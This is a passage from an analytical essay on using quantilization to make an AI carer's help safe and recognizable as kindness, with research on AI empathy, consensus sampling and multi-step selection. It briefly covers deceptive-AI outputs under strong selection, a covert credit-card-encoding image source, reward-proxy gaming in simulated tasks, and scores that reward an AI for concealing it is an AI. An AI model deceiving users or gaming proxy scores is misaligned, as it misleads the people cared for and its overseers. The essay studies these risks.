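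Overestimating carers' kindness is in some ways a safe error, because a model that underestimates how often carers steal leads to an AI that steals less. But all these tests cover common choices. Einwiller and colleagues collected at most 100 responses for each model and condition, and Huang and colleagues used 200 human decisions per game for one of their main tasks. Samples that small give almost no information about an action that one carer in a million would take, so m remains unknown for the acts that matter most to the bound.

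Dividing $100 is also very different from caring for someone, though giving advice is a little closer. Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, found that an older model's advice to players was sensitive to reciprocity but not to strategic risk. Emotional support is hard even to measure, because comfort has no natural unit like a share of the money.

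### Language models as a ready-made distribution

Nobody knows how to write down the distribution of human care by hand. The natural alternative is to use a language model, which has already learned from an enormous amount of human text. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn suggests having such a model write as a good person would.

Such a model comes in a *pretrained* version, which only predicts text, and an *aligned* version, which has been trained further to give answers people approve of. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 such pairs predicted about 10,000 human decisions in bargaining and other multi-round games. The pretrained version predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to alignment pulling predictions toward behavior people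 endorse, whereas real players bluff, retaliate and respond to what happened earlier.

In games with only one round, however, the aligned versions won about four times as often as they lost. They also did better in the first round of longer games, before any history had built up. Care for the old man is a long relationship where both sides remember kindnesses and slights, so the pretrained version is probably the better record of what carers do. Designers might still prefer the aligned version because it is closer to what people think carers should do. They would then be choosing carers whom people consider exemplary over ordinary ones.

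Jermyn describes another danger, which wouldn't arise with data from real carers. As selection gets stronger, the model might produce the actions of a deceptive AI pretending to be a very capable and good human. Human text contains many stories about such AIs, and a continuation that fits one of these stories can look just like the work of an excellent carer.

A more basic objection is that text records what people say about care more than what carers do. Routine visits make up 40 percent of what carers do in the carer example, but hardly anyone writes about them. People write about deathbed reconciliations, scandals and murders by nurses, and novelists invent more of them. A model that used these proportions as the frequencies of real acts would have a large m for dramatic acts, such as the call from the dead wife.

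Euphemisms may hide ordinary harms. If a night worker sedates a noisy resident and writes that she "helped him settle", the model learns that good carers help people settle. An AI that picks this phrase still has to decide how to carry it out, and the text may not show that the worker used a drug.

Recordings of actual care would be better evidence, though they would require consent from people at their most vulnerable. Training a model further on what people do can help considerably. Huang and colleagues trained two models on about 650,000 examples from experiments, surveys and research papers. The models' scores for matching the whole range of human responses improved by 46 to 63 percent, but their predictions about individuals improved by only 4 to 12 percent.

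### Asking for help when unsure

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps every hypothesis about human behavior that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three plausible hypotheses put sedation at 1, 2 and 6 percent, the imitator uses 1 percent. If one of them assigns zero probability to the call from the dead wife, the imitator does too. The probabilities add up to less than 100 percent, and the remainder is the chance that the AI asks a human what to do.

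If the true description of the carers is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the carers do. Then m is at most 1 for every action, and the original bound of 1/q holds for real human carers. A quantilizer keeps this protection if it reserves the remaining probability for asking instead of spreading it over the other actions.

The AI should need to ask less often as it learns. In earlier work, Cohen and others proved that the cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite sum, however long the AI runs. The probability of asking can still fall slowly, for example from one in ten after a thousand choices to one in a hundred after a million.

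Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic problem. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the plausible hypotheses. They are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group may have missed an important hypothesis.

Asking a human for help also works only if someone is free to respond. A flood or an epidemic would be unfamiliar to every carer AI at once, so all of them would ask for human help just when people were least able to give it.

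### Requiring several models to agree

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, developed a method that designers could run on existing models, as long as they can read off the probabilities. It needs several models, some of which are safe, but nobody has to know which ones. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick one of the models at random and draw an answer from it.
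2. Find the probability that every model gives to this answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all of them, where s is the number of models assumed to be safe.

If no answer passes after R rounds, the method abstains. Kalai and colleagues proved that, for any definition of harm, the chance of a harmful answer is at most R times the average chance across the s safest models. Like a quantilizer's bound, this limits the probability of each action.

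Suppose two accurate models assign the call from the dead wife a probability of one in a million, and a third assigns it one in ten thousand. With s = 2, the method would accept the call about 3 percent of the times it was drawn. Over four rounds, the total probability of accepting the call would be at most four in a million. A quantilizer at q = 0.1 that drew its options this way, counting abstentions as options, would make the call at most once in 25,000 cases, compared with at most once in 1,000 using the third model alone.

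Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image requests, using three image sources, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time, but consensus sampling never did. It abstained on 37 percent of requests with one round and on none with four. The rigged source was deliberately easy to expose, and with only 30 requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12 percent.

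Agreement is much harder to find in language, since two good models may produce entirely different words to comfort the same man and assign almost no probability to each other's sentences. The method would then nearly always abstain. It suits short lists of options better, so an AI could use it to choose between visiting the man and phoning his family, and settle the wording some other way. Kalai and colleagues also warn that the risk accumulates with repeated use.

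Agreement is weak evidence when the models share their mistakes. If all three learned from the same films, they may all overstate the chance of the call, and the method would count their agreement as a reason to trust the estimate. Designers would need models trained on different records, perhaps from different countries or kinds of care, but more varied models would also agree less often.

The theorem counts abstention as perfectly safe, which is reasonable when the task is generating a picture of a horse but not when it is helping a man who has fallen in his kitchen. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less. When every round fails, it flips a coin to decide whether to return one of the rejected answers on which the models agreed most. For a caretaking AI, it would be better to choose a fallback in advance, such as calling a neighbor or an ambulance,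 and to test it like any other action.

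## Whether ordinary help is recognizable as kindness

Even a perfect model of human carers would only predict what carers do. Under the proposal, people are also supposed to recognize the AI's help as kindness.

Whether ordinary help is recognizable as kindness depends on four properties that help can have. It can be typical of human carers, recognizable as care, wanted by the recipient, and good for him. Help is recognizable as care if someone who knew the facts would say the carer was looking after the person. A visitor who brings a bored patient the newspaper gives help that has all four properties. Any two of them can occur separately, but they are easy to treat as one because so much everyday help has them all.

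| The help is | But it is not | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Recognizable as care | Night staff routinely sedate a whole ward to keep it quiet |
| Typical | Wanted | Visitors discuss the old man with his daughter while he sits beside her |
| Typical | Good for him | Doctors of an earlier generation order weeks of bed rest for a bad back |
| Recognizable as care | Wanted | A neighbor brings supper every night to a widower who wants to be left alone |
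| Recognizable as care | Good for him | A mother pays her son's gambling debts for the fifth time |
| Wanted | Good for him | A friend supplies more sleeping pills than the doctor prescribed |

Some plainly kind acts are rare, such as donating a kidney to a stranger. Help can also be unwanted when it is badly needed, as when a child doesn't want an injection.

Quantilizing directly controls only how typical the AI's actions are. The welfare score may favor what the man wants or what is good for him, depending on the designers' choice. The rule doesn't require care to be recognizable, so something else has to make it recognizable.

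### From typical to kind

No published work seems to spell out why typical help would be recognizable as kindness, but the reasoning probably goes like this:

1. Human carers mostly act kindly.
2. Picking from the top fraction of what they do keeps the AI's actions mostly kind.
3. An act that is kind when a human carer does it is also kind when the AI does it.
4. People can tell that it is kind, even when they know an AI did it.

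If all four premises are true, people will mostly recognize the AI's help as kindness.

Carers mostly act kindly in the sense that the great majority of visits probably include no abuse, despite the high rates of abuse in institutions. But a lot of care is neither kind nor unkind. A nurse who changes forty dressings a day does necessary work, and few of her patients would call each dressing a kindness. The share of acts that people would recognize as kind is therefore smaller than the share free of abuse.

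Selection can shrink the share of kind acts further, because the cost bound allows it to multiply the share of acts that are not kind by up to 1/q. The table shows the smallest share of kind acts that the bound guarantees.

| Kind acts among human carers | Guaranteed at q = 0.5 | Guaranteed at q = 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 80% | 0% |
| 95% | 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% |

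So if q is small, human help has to be much more than "mostly kind". In the carer example, 97 percent of what carers do is harmless. At q = 0.1, this guarantees that at least 70 percent of what the AI does is harmless, and the actual figure is about 80 percent. A score that ranks kind acts above unkind ones would do better than the guarantee, and with mild selection even a poor score leaves most of the AI's acts kind.

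Very generous acts stay rare as well. If one carer in 100,000 would take a lonely man into her own home, an AI at q = 0.1 would do the equivalent at most once in 10,000 cases. Nearly all of its kindness would be ordinary. That may make it easier to recognize, because people tend to be suspicious of very large favors from a powerful stranger.

### Everyone's carer

A neighbor who keeps an old man's spare key is being helpful. If one AI kept the spare key to every house in the country, it would have acquired each key through the same neighborly act, but it and anyone who gained control of it could enter all the houses at once. Similarly, a carer who remembers what the man told her about his marriage is attentive, but an AI that remembers what everyone in town has said about their marriages has a surveillance file on the town.

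This objection challenges the claim that an act stays kind when the AI does it. The cost bound doesn't answer it, because the bound adds up the hidden cost of each act separately. Records of separate human carers contain little trace of harm that depends on how many people receive the same act.

Suppose 5 percent of carers, each for their own reasons, recommend a certain care home, and the recommendation scores very well. At q = 0.1, the AI could recommend that home to half the people who ask. Each recommendation is ordinary, but together they could fill one home and force several others to close. The AI could also pass one wrong idea about diet on to everybody, whereas a thousand carers with different wrong ideas would each harm only a few people.

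Random choice preserves some of the variety in human advice if a quantilizer draws separately for each person. A maximizer would send everyone in the same situation to the same home, as would a quantilizer that drew once and applied the result to everyone.

Designers could instead treat a policy for the whole population as a single action, but no individual carer has ever taken one. The nearest precedents are the policies of health services, churches and governments. People constrain these institutions with rules, appeals and elections because they don't trust them the way they trust a neighbor.

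Comforting messages offer some evidence of how uniform AI care might become. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to 101 people who had asked for support on Reddit. Three language models wrote some of the replies, and paid writers with a background in psychology wrote the others. The researchers marked where each reply used any of ten tactics, such as validating feelings, giving advice or asking a question.

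One template fit 83 to 90 percent of the models' replies but 40 percent of the human ones. A typical reply that fits it begins by restating the person's problem and validating their feelings, then alternates between advice and reassurance. On 1,000 other posts, the template fit 60 to 83 percent of replies from three newer models, compared with 6 percent of top-rated comments by Reddit users.

In the first comparison, readers rated the models' replies as more empathic than the human ones, by 0.37 to 0.45 standard deviations. So each copy of the template may be welcome on its own, but ratings of single replies can't show what happens when a whole town gets the same one. A widow who treasures a condolence letter may value it less once she learns that everyone on her street got the same letter. A quantilizer that sampled from real human letters would start with more variety than these models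 have, but if it ranked the letters by how empathic readers find them, it would probably move back toward the template.

### Behavior without the motive

Another objection is that an agent can behave like a carer without caring. A con man courting a widow may do everything a sincere suitor does until he has her savings. Soares has argued that many traits, such as a reputation for honesty, could serve the purpose that kindness served for human ancestors without involving any kindness.

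Motives matter partly because they predict what an agent will do when circumstances change. This matters less for a quantilizer than for the con man, because the quantilizer's behavior comes from its selection rule and the record of human carers. An indifferent quantilizer and a loving one with the same score would act alike as long as both kept following the rule.

But people also want the care itself. A father who learns that his son visits only for the inheritance has lost something, even if the visits continue as before. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes a debate about whether this should count against AI. Some scholars think AI expressions of empathy are fake and even deceptive, because AI has no feelings to share. Others think what matters is whether the recipient feels comforted, and point out that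 an AI doesn't tire of listening.

An AI that copies how people comfort each other can also end up lying, for example by saying "I lost my wife too," which would be kind and honest from a widower. Personal disclosures are common in human comfort, and appeared in 68 percent of the Reddit comments that Gueorguieva and colleagues studied. Designers would have to remove the ones that are false for an AI from the base distribution, which would also remove much of the comfort people offer.

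They would also have to add the statement "I am an AI". No human carer truthfully says this to a patient, so its base probability is roughly zero, and a quantilizer that sampled only from human conduct would almost never say it. People would then recognize the AI's help as kindness partly because they mistook the AI for a human.

### The same words from a machine

Several recent experiments tested whether people find a message less kind when they believe an AI wrote it. Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but some participants believed another participant had written theirs. Those participants rated their replies 0.34 standard deviations more empathic than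 the others did, a fairly small difference.

Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this study with a different AI model and 272 participants and found a difference of 0.47. Across their studies, Rubin and colleagues found that the effect came mainly from replies that emphasized shared feeling and care. Even a suspicion that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply lowered its ratings.

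In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025), 1,454 participants each read a medical question from an online forum and an answer from either a physician or ChatGPT, and imagined being the patient. The study varied both who wrote the answer and who was named as its author. The table shows the average ratings for empathy, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Real author | Participants believed a physician wrote it | Participants believed a chatbot wrote it |
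|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Believing that a human wrote an answer added about 0.3 points, while the chatbot actually having written it added about a full point. The effect sizes (partial eta squared) were 0.17 for the stated author and 0.60 for the real one. Trained coders who didn't know who wrote the answers judged the physicians' answers much more hurried, so the physicians were not at their best.

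*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found even less effect from the label. The study used 100 pieces of advice for a friend facing a breakup, half written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the stated author made no significant difference. In the second, 500 participants saw a reminder of the stated author on every page. Advice labeled as human then scored 0.26 standard deviations higher for quality and 0.21 higher for whether the author seemed to share the friend's feelings. The label still had no significant effect on whether the author seemed to understand the friend or to want to help. Festor and colleagues had chosen the most human-sounding texts, which may have reduced the effect.

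These results support the premise that people can recognize kindness from an AI, at least in writing, though they rate it modestly lower when they believe an AI wrote it. Festor and colleagues suggest that people respond more to cues in the language than to beliefs about what produced it, so an AI could supply those cues along with terrible advice. The highest ratings in the physician experiment went to chatbot answers that participants attributed to a physician, so a score based on perceived empathy would reward an AI for hiding what it is.

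People can also recognize an AI's help as kind and still prefer help from a human. Wenger and colleagues let participants choose, before each reply, whether it would come from a human or an AI, and always labeled the source truthfully. In their first three studies, participants chose the human 57, 58 and 62 percent of the time, but rated the AI's replies higher when they chose the AI. Someone who expects more comfort from a person may have good reasons that a rating of one message doesn't capture. An AI that cared about what people want would have to take that preference seriously, even when its own help would be rated higher.

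### Whether the helper would ask

Christiano and Soares disagreed about whether a powerful helper would notice that its help was unwelcome. As Christiano summarized the view he opposed, humans might spend a billionth of their resources on helping fish, but if the fish could see the future this would bring them, they would find it as objectionable as people find being murdered.

Christiano thought ordinary people don't help in this way, because they change course when their help is disliked. He conceded that some utilitarians, who judge actions by their total effect on well-being, might continue without reflecting, but he considered this unusual. He thought most people would ask the creatures, learn that they did not want to be murdered, and not murder them. He therefore found it misleading to suggest that only a rare and exact form of caring could avoid such outcomes.

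Soares replied that he was mainly imagining creatures who endorsed every step toward an outcome they would have refused at the start, rather than creatures who hated the help. In his scenario, nobody works out beforehand what the creatures would want on reflection, or checks the result against it.

Christiano claimed only that helpers wouldn't impose something the recipients considered as bad as death, not that they would discover anyone's ideal wishes. He imagined a weaker species, about as coherent in its wants as humans are, debating what to expect from approaching humans. One member hopes the humans will leave them a trillionth of the universe and let them get on with their lives. Another is sure the humans will remake their society in a way about as bad as murder. Christiano sided with the first, because in practice respecting others' preferences usually involves respecting their autonomy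 and their current wishes.

Soares still thought a helper could easily wreck weaker beings by fulfilling their wishes, if the beings got power before wisdom. He thought even helpers who tried to work out what the beings would want on reflection would be tempted to bend the answer toward their own values. Another participant asked why a worried helper couldn't just leave the beings alone. This participant took "doing right by" someone to mean whatever that person would mean by it, including their views on how to reflect.

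Both men can be right, since they are worried about different failures. Suppose the AI offers to do the old man's shopping, then to answer his letters, then to decide which visitors to let in. He accepts each offer because it makes his life easier than it was the month before. Two years later he decides almost nothing for himself, which he would have refused if anyone had described it at the start. Having the AI stop whenever he objects would not have prevented this, because he accepted every step.

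Asking would still help if the AI asked about the long-term result as well as the next step. It could tell him that by next year he would be making few decisions of his own, and ask whether he wanted that. Human carers seldom ask this, partly because they can seldom take over so much of anyone's life. Leaving him alone wouldn't always work either, since he may be unable to wash or cook.

### Kind to an imagined human

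Consulting people also assumes that the AI's kindness is directed at the people who actually exist. Habryka doubted that it would stay that way. He suggested that an AI with some concern for human-like beings would compare them to an idealized human that it found much more rewarding to be kind to. He likened this ideal to a superstimulus, which exaggerates a real stimulus and provokes a stronger response. He speculated that a language model's ideal might be a mind much better than any human at producing internet text.

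His broader point was that "agent", "existing" and "preferences" might turn out to be confused concepts. He compared people who rely on them to someone in a pre-modern society who is shocked that future humans will do nothing for the gods in the sky. Those future humans no longer think of the world in terms of gods, so they don't feel that they have abandoned them. Habryka thought that after enough reflection he would probably give no special consideration to the beings who happened to be alive in 2022.

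Christiano doubted that humans would give up 99 percent of their kindness to existing beings if they had time to reflect, and he thought most people would find the idea that they would strange. Another participant argued that an AI that started with any kindness would foresee a horrifying result and steer its own development away from it. Habryka replied to such arguments that people would endorse where their own reflection led, but not necessarily where an AI's reflection led.

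Quantilizing partly answers his objection, because the base distribution consists of things carers do for actual people. An AI that samples from visits to this old man can't easily direct its help at an idealized version of him. But the welfare score could still favor what would suit an idealized person. Suppose the AI learned what makes a life go well from people who write about their feelings online. It might then rank a long talk about grief above an afternoon of fishing in silence, and the old man would keep getting conversations meant for someone more talkative. Human carers make the same mistake when they buy presents to suit the grandson they wish they had, though the real grandson can usually avoid them.

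### A habit of asking and a rule to ask

An AI that samples from the behavior of human carers may not ask before it acts, even if they usually do, because selecting for high scores can filter out asking. Suppose carers ask first 70 percent of the time. At q = 0.1, the AI samples only from the top-scoring tenth of their behavior. If acting without asking scores better, that tenth could come entirely from the 30 percent of cases in which carers don't ask, so the AI may never ask. At q = 0.5, it would ask at least 40 percent of the time, because those cases can make up at most 30 of the top 50 percentage points.

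Asking the man could easily lower a score, because it takes time and he sometimes says no to something that would have raised his mood. Asking would probably score better if the score were based on his later approval rather than his mood that day.

If the base distribution is a language model, the habit of asking about the person may be missing before selection begins. In the first comparison by Gueorguieva and colleagues, only 1 to 11 percent of the models' replies included a question about the person's feelings or situation. These were single replies to strangers, where a question is less useful than in a conversation, but much of the data on what people like also comes from single replies. Ruben and colleagues left out answers that asked for more information because these would have implied a continuing conversation. A score trained on ratings like theirs couldn't reflect the value of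 asking.

The alternative is an explicit rule that the AI must ask before it acts and accept a refusal. Designers could apply it by removing every action without consent from the base distribution. If carers ask 70 percent of the time, then at q = 0.1 the AI could be up to about 14 times as likely as human carers to take a remaining action, instead of 10 times. That seems a modest increase in exchange for a protection that doesn't depend on the score.

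A rule that the AI must ask before helping needs exceptions for people who are unconscious or have severe dementia. Someone who has to approve every cup of tea will also soon approve everything without listening. The AI would choose how to ask, too, and if its score rises when the person agrees, it will favor leading questions like "You'd like me to take care of that, wouldn't you?" Designers could reduce this by ranking only the help and having the AI ask in fixed, neutral words.

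A consent rule works best together with the base distribution. An AI that only had to ask for consent could end up granting wishes in the way Soares feared, such as giving permanent bliss to a man who requests it in despair. Sampling from what human carers do makes that very unlikely, because hardly any carer would agree to such a request. The consent rule, in turn, stops the AI from copying ordinary things that carers do to people who don't want them.

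*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that Anthropic tries to give its Claude models through training. Anthropic wants Claude to help people as a good person would, and expects it to reason with human concepts because it learned from human text. This ties Claude's care to human standards, though more to those of an exemplary person than an average one.

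Much of the guidance concerns the gap between what people want and what is good for them. Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", look for the goals behind them, and respect people's right to decide about their own lives. If a user wants software fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then do it the user's way. Claude should also care about the user's long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic or dishonest.

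Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to strict rules, partly because of how training generalizes. They worry that if a model is taught to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. A rule to ask first could go wrong in the same way if the AI came to treat consent as protection against blame. But they also think clear rules make most sense when mistakes would do serious harm. By that reasoning, an AI carer should have a firm rule for anything hard to undo, such as selling the man's house or changing his medication, and could rely on ordinary human habits for the tea.

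When rules fail to anticipate a situation, Anthropic wants Claude to be able to identify the best action, whereas a quantilizer deliberately doesn't look for it. Anthropic relies on good values to make that search safe, but acknowledges that training is imperfect and that a model could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views. Anthropic therefore gives priority to Claude not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct it, even when Claude is confident that it is right. This restraint is a broader version of accepting a refusal, and it also protects people who were never in a position to refuse.

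## Many choices in a row

Looking after the old man takes thousands of choices, and the AI could apply its rule to them in two ways. In *step-by-step quantilization*, it ranks the actions open to it each day and picks one from the top tenth. In *whole-plan quantilization*, it ranks complete courses of action, such as whole years of care, and picks one from the top tenth. Picking a whole plan is a single choice, so the cost bound applies unchanged. Going step by step is much easier, but the bound then limits each step separately and allows a much higher total cost.

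### Two games

Taylor illustrated the difference with two unrelated games. In each game, the player names a number from 0 to 1 and scores that number. Every number is equally likely in the base distribution. Let q be 0.125.

A player who quantilizes each game separately always names two numbers above 0.875. Someone choosing at random does that one time in 64, so if all the harm comes from such pairs, separate quantilizing multiplies the expected harm by 64. A player who quantilizes the two games jointly picks from the top eighth of all pairs, those adding up to at least 1.5, such as 0.6 and 0.95. No pair is more than eight times as likely as under random choice, so the expected harm grows at most eightfold.

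The separate player has a higher average total, 1.875 compared with 1.667, because separate quantilizing selects harder. Quantilizing the pair at q = 1/64 would give a similar average, about 1.88, and could also multiply the harm by 64.

The same thing happens in longer sequences. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. No step is more than 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer as under human carers, so after T steps:

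P(sequence) ≤ (1/q)^T × B(sequence)

| Choices in a row | Highest probability ratio at q = 0.1 | q per choice that keeps the ratio at 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 10 million | 0.72 |
| 30 | 10^30 | 0.93 |
| 365 | 10^365 | 0.994 |

Sedation reaches this limit in the carer example. Human carers sedate the man on 2 percent of days. If the days are independent, they sedate him on all seven days of a week about once in 780 billion weeks. An AI that quantilizes daily at q = 0.1 does so about once in 78,000 weeks, which is ten million times as often.

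Most sequences stay well below the limit, because something that carers already do half the time can at most double in frequency. Best-of-N sampling behaves similarly. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the chosen answers have a KL divergence from the original model of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.4 for N = 10. If the model has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the divergence stays below about 0.7 however large N is.

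Developers also use best-of-N step by step. *CoDe* (2025) applies it to image generators, which produce a picture by removing noise in many small steps, and selects again after each block of steps. This multiplies the limit on divergence for one selection by the number of blocks, so ten rounds of best-of-10 could reach a divergence of 14. Selecting block by block is attractive because it takes less computation. According to Beirami and colleagues, it generally gives a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with an N about ten times smaller.

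### When repetition does no extra harm

Repetition is harmless, in the sense that it doesn't weaken the cost bound, if two conditions hold. The total hidden cost must be a sum of separate costs, each of which depends on one action alone. And the AI's earlier choices must not change the situations it faces later. The expected cost of each choice is then at most 1/q times the human figure for that choice, and adding up all the choices gives

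total hidden cost ≤ (1/q) × total hidden cost of human carers

Tactless remarks, for example, might roughly meet these conditions.

Taylor warned that it may be dangerous to assume that harm adds up across choices, and gave an example in which it doesn't. A trading AI buys or sells one share every minute, and human-like trading would be a coin toss between the two. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program, so the right sequence of trades would start up a hostile AI. Each trade has a base probability of 50 percent, so no trader can make any of them more than twice as likely. Someone who assumed that harm adds up would conclude that the trading AI is at most twice as harmful as a coin toss. But the harm comes only from the sequence as a whole.

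A quantilizer that chose each trade independently wouldn't produce that program, as Taylor noted, because it wouldn't select trades for what they spell out together. But in caretaking, small favors can add up to harm without anyone selecting for it. Suppose human carers make the old man's breakfast on 30 percent of mornings and otherwise let him make it himself. He is more content on the mornings when they make it. If they make it on at least 24 mornings out of 30, he gets out of practice and soon can't cook.

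If human carers decide independently each morning, this happens in about one month in 46 million. An AI that quantilizes daily at q = 0.5 makes breakfast on 60 percent of mornings, and he loses the ability to cook in 1.7 percent of months. At q = 0.1 the AI makes breakfast every morning, so he is certain to lose that ability in the first month. Yet on any given morning this AI is only 3.3 times as likely as a human carer to make his breakfast.

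Quantilizing over whole months at q = 0.1 would keep the risk below about one in 4.6 million. But real carers have habits, and some probably do make breakfast every day, so the true human rate is higher than one in 46 million, and the limit for the AI rises with it.

### A year with the old man

The carer example described one decision. The table shows what happens if the AI faces the same decision every day for a year. It leaves out permanent bliss for the moment and treats the days as independent.

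| Days in the year | Human carers | AI choosing each day at q = 0.1 | AI choosing a whole year at q = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine visit | 146 | 0 | 131 |
| Sitting and talking | 110 | 0 | 112 |
| Visits from family | 69 | 0 | 76 |
| Reunion with an old friend | 29 | 292 | 33 |
| Sedation | 7 | 73 | 9 |
| Taking over his affairs | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The AI that chooses daily brings the man's old friend to see him on 292 days of the year and never sits and talks with him. Arranging one reunion is kind, but very few friendships would survive 292 in a year. The hidden costs in the original example don't include this harm because it comes entirely from repetition.

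The AI that chooses a whole year stays close to the human mix, but it raises the average daily score only from 4.48 to about 4.69, compared with 8.20 for daily selection. Good and bad days mostly cancel out over a year, so even the best tenth of years are only slightly better than average. In reality, some carers are better than others all year round, so whole years would differ more and selecting among them would help more.

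Permanent bliss has a base probability of 0.0001 a day, and quantilizing with q = 0.1 raises it to 0.001. Over a year, the probability that it happens is 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31 percent, under the AI and 1 − 0.9999^365, or about 3.6 percent, under human carers. Among a million people, cases would grow from 1,000 on the first day to about 306,000 by the end of the year under the AI, and from 100 to about 36,000 under human carers.

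The yearly risk is still less than ten times the human risk, because a single act causes all the harm. But a base probability that seemed small for one decision is far too large for one made every day. To keep the yearly risk below one in 1,000 at q = 0.1, human carers would have to choose permanent bliss on fewer than about one in 3.65 million days.

Whole-plan quantilization doesn't help here. A man in permanent bliss scores 10 on every remaining day, so nearly every year that includes the bliss ranks in the top tenth. An AI that picked a whole year at q = 0.1 would put him into bliss about 35 percent of the time, slightly more often than the AI that chose daily. Choosing whole plans protects against harmful combinations of ordinary acts but gives no extra protection against a single disastrous act.

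A daily quantilizer could also keep the whole year's probability ratio within 10, but its q would have to be 0.1^(1/365), or about 0.994, which is nearly imitation. The AI would replace about two routine visits a year with something better, and its average score would rise from 4.48 to 4.50. Within the same limit, it would do better to imitate carers on 364 days and quantilize at q = 0.1 on the day that matters most, perhaps when the family decides whether he should move into a nursing home.

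Ranking whole years is also hard. A plan has to cover what the AI would do if the man fell ill or quarreled with his daughter, so the AI would be ranking sets of rules for every situation and would need to forecast how each set would turn out. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* extends its random choice between situations to plans that pass through several of them. The extended method favors plans that collect reward in many different situations, since such a plan is bad only if the score is wrong in all of them.

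### Limiting how often situations occur

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, developed a version of quantilization for sequences of decisions. It limits how often the AI brings about each situation, rather than how often it takes each action. In her model, the world is always in one of a finite number of states, and each action changes the probabilities of the next state. For human carers and for the AI, one can work out the share of time spent in each state, with later times usually counting for less. Kosoy's agent then chooses the behavior that maximizes

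average score − η × (largest ratio of the AI's share of time in any state to the human share)

Here η is the maximum hidden harm that human carers could be doing on average, which corresponds to the base cost. The second term is the maximum hidden harm the AI could be doing, so the AI maximizes its guaranteed value. It can always imitate human carers, which makes the ratio 1, so its guaranteed value is never lower than theirs.

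This would prevent the slide into dependence if the ability to cook were part of the state. Suppose people like the old man are unable to make a meal for 1 percent of their time under human care. If the AI's largest ratio is 10, the people it looks after will be unable to for at most 10 percent of their time, even if each breakfast it made them seemed harmless.

Kosoy assumes that hidden harm depends only on the current state and adds up over time. The state must therefore include everything that matters, including the slow effects of past choices. In the trading example, it would have to include the other computer's record. Kosoy proved that an agent can compute its best behavior in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so the method isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But that size includes the number of states, and 1,000 yes-or-no facts about a person's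 life allow 2^1000 possible states. The agent also has to know how its actions change the state, which nobody knows precisely for an old man and his family.

### Insulin, traffic and tomatoes

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tested a similar idea on simulated tasks. The researchers trained agents on flawed scores and penalized them for moving away from a reasonable starting policy. In some runs the penalty was based on differences in the actions chosen in each situation, and in others on differences in how often the agent reached each situation and what it did there.

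In the clearest case, an agent decides how much insulin to give simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The real goal is the patient's health, but the score puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. If the agent gives slightly less insulin each time, its actions stay close to the starting policy's, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

The table gives the agents' results on the real goal, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five runs at the best penalty strength.

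| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the real goal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Road traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

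Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than its starting policy. Penalizing actions prevented this, but for blood sugar and the pandemic it didn't improve on the starting policy. Penalizing situations as well gave better results on all four tasks. For blood sugar, it achieved most of the improvement that training on the real goal would have brought.

The comparison is somewhat generous because finding the best penalty strength requires knowing the real goal. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that the penalty on situations worked over a wider range of strengths, so an uninformed guess would be less likely to fail.

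They also proved that nearly every penalty based on actions alone fails to guarantee an improvement on the starting policy. Their proof uses a small chance, repeated at every step, of moving permanently into a worse state. In care, this could be a decision to move the old man into a nursing home. If the chance that carers decide this is 0.1 percent each day, he has a 52 percent chance of being in a home after two years. An AI that doubles the daily chance to 0.2 percent behaves almost the same as the carers on any given day, but raises the two-year chance to 77 percent.

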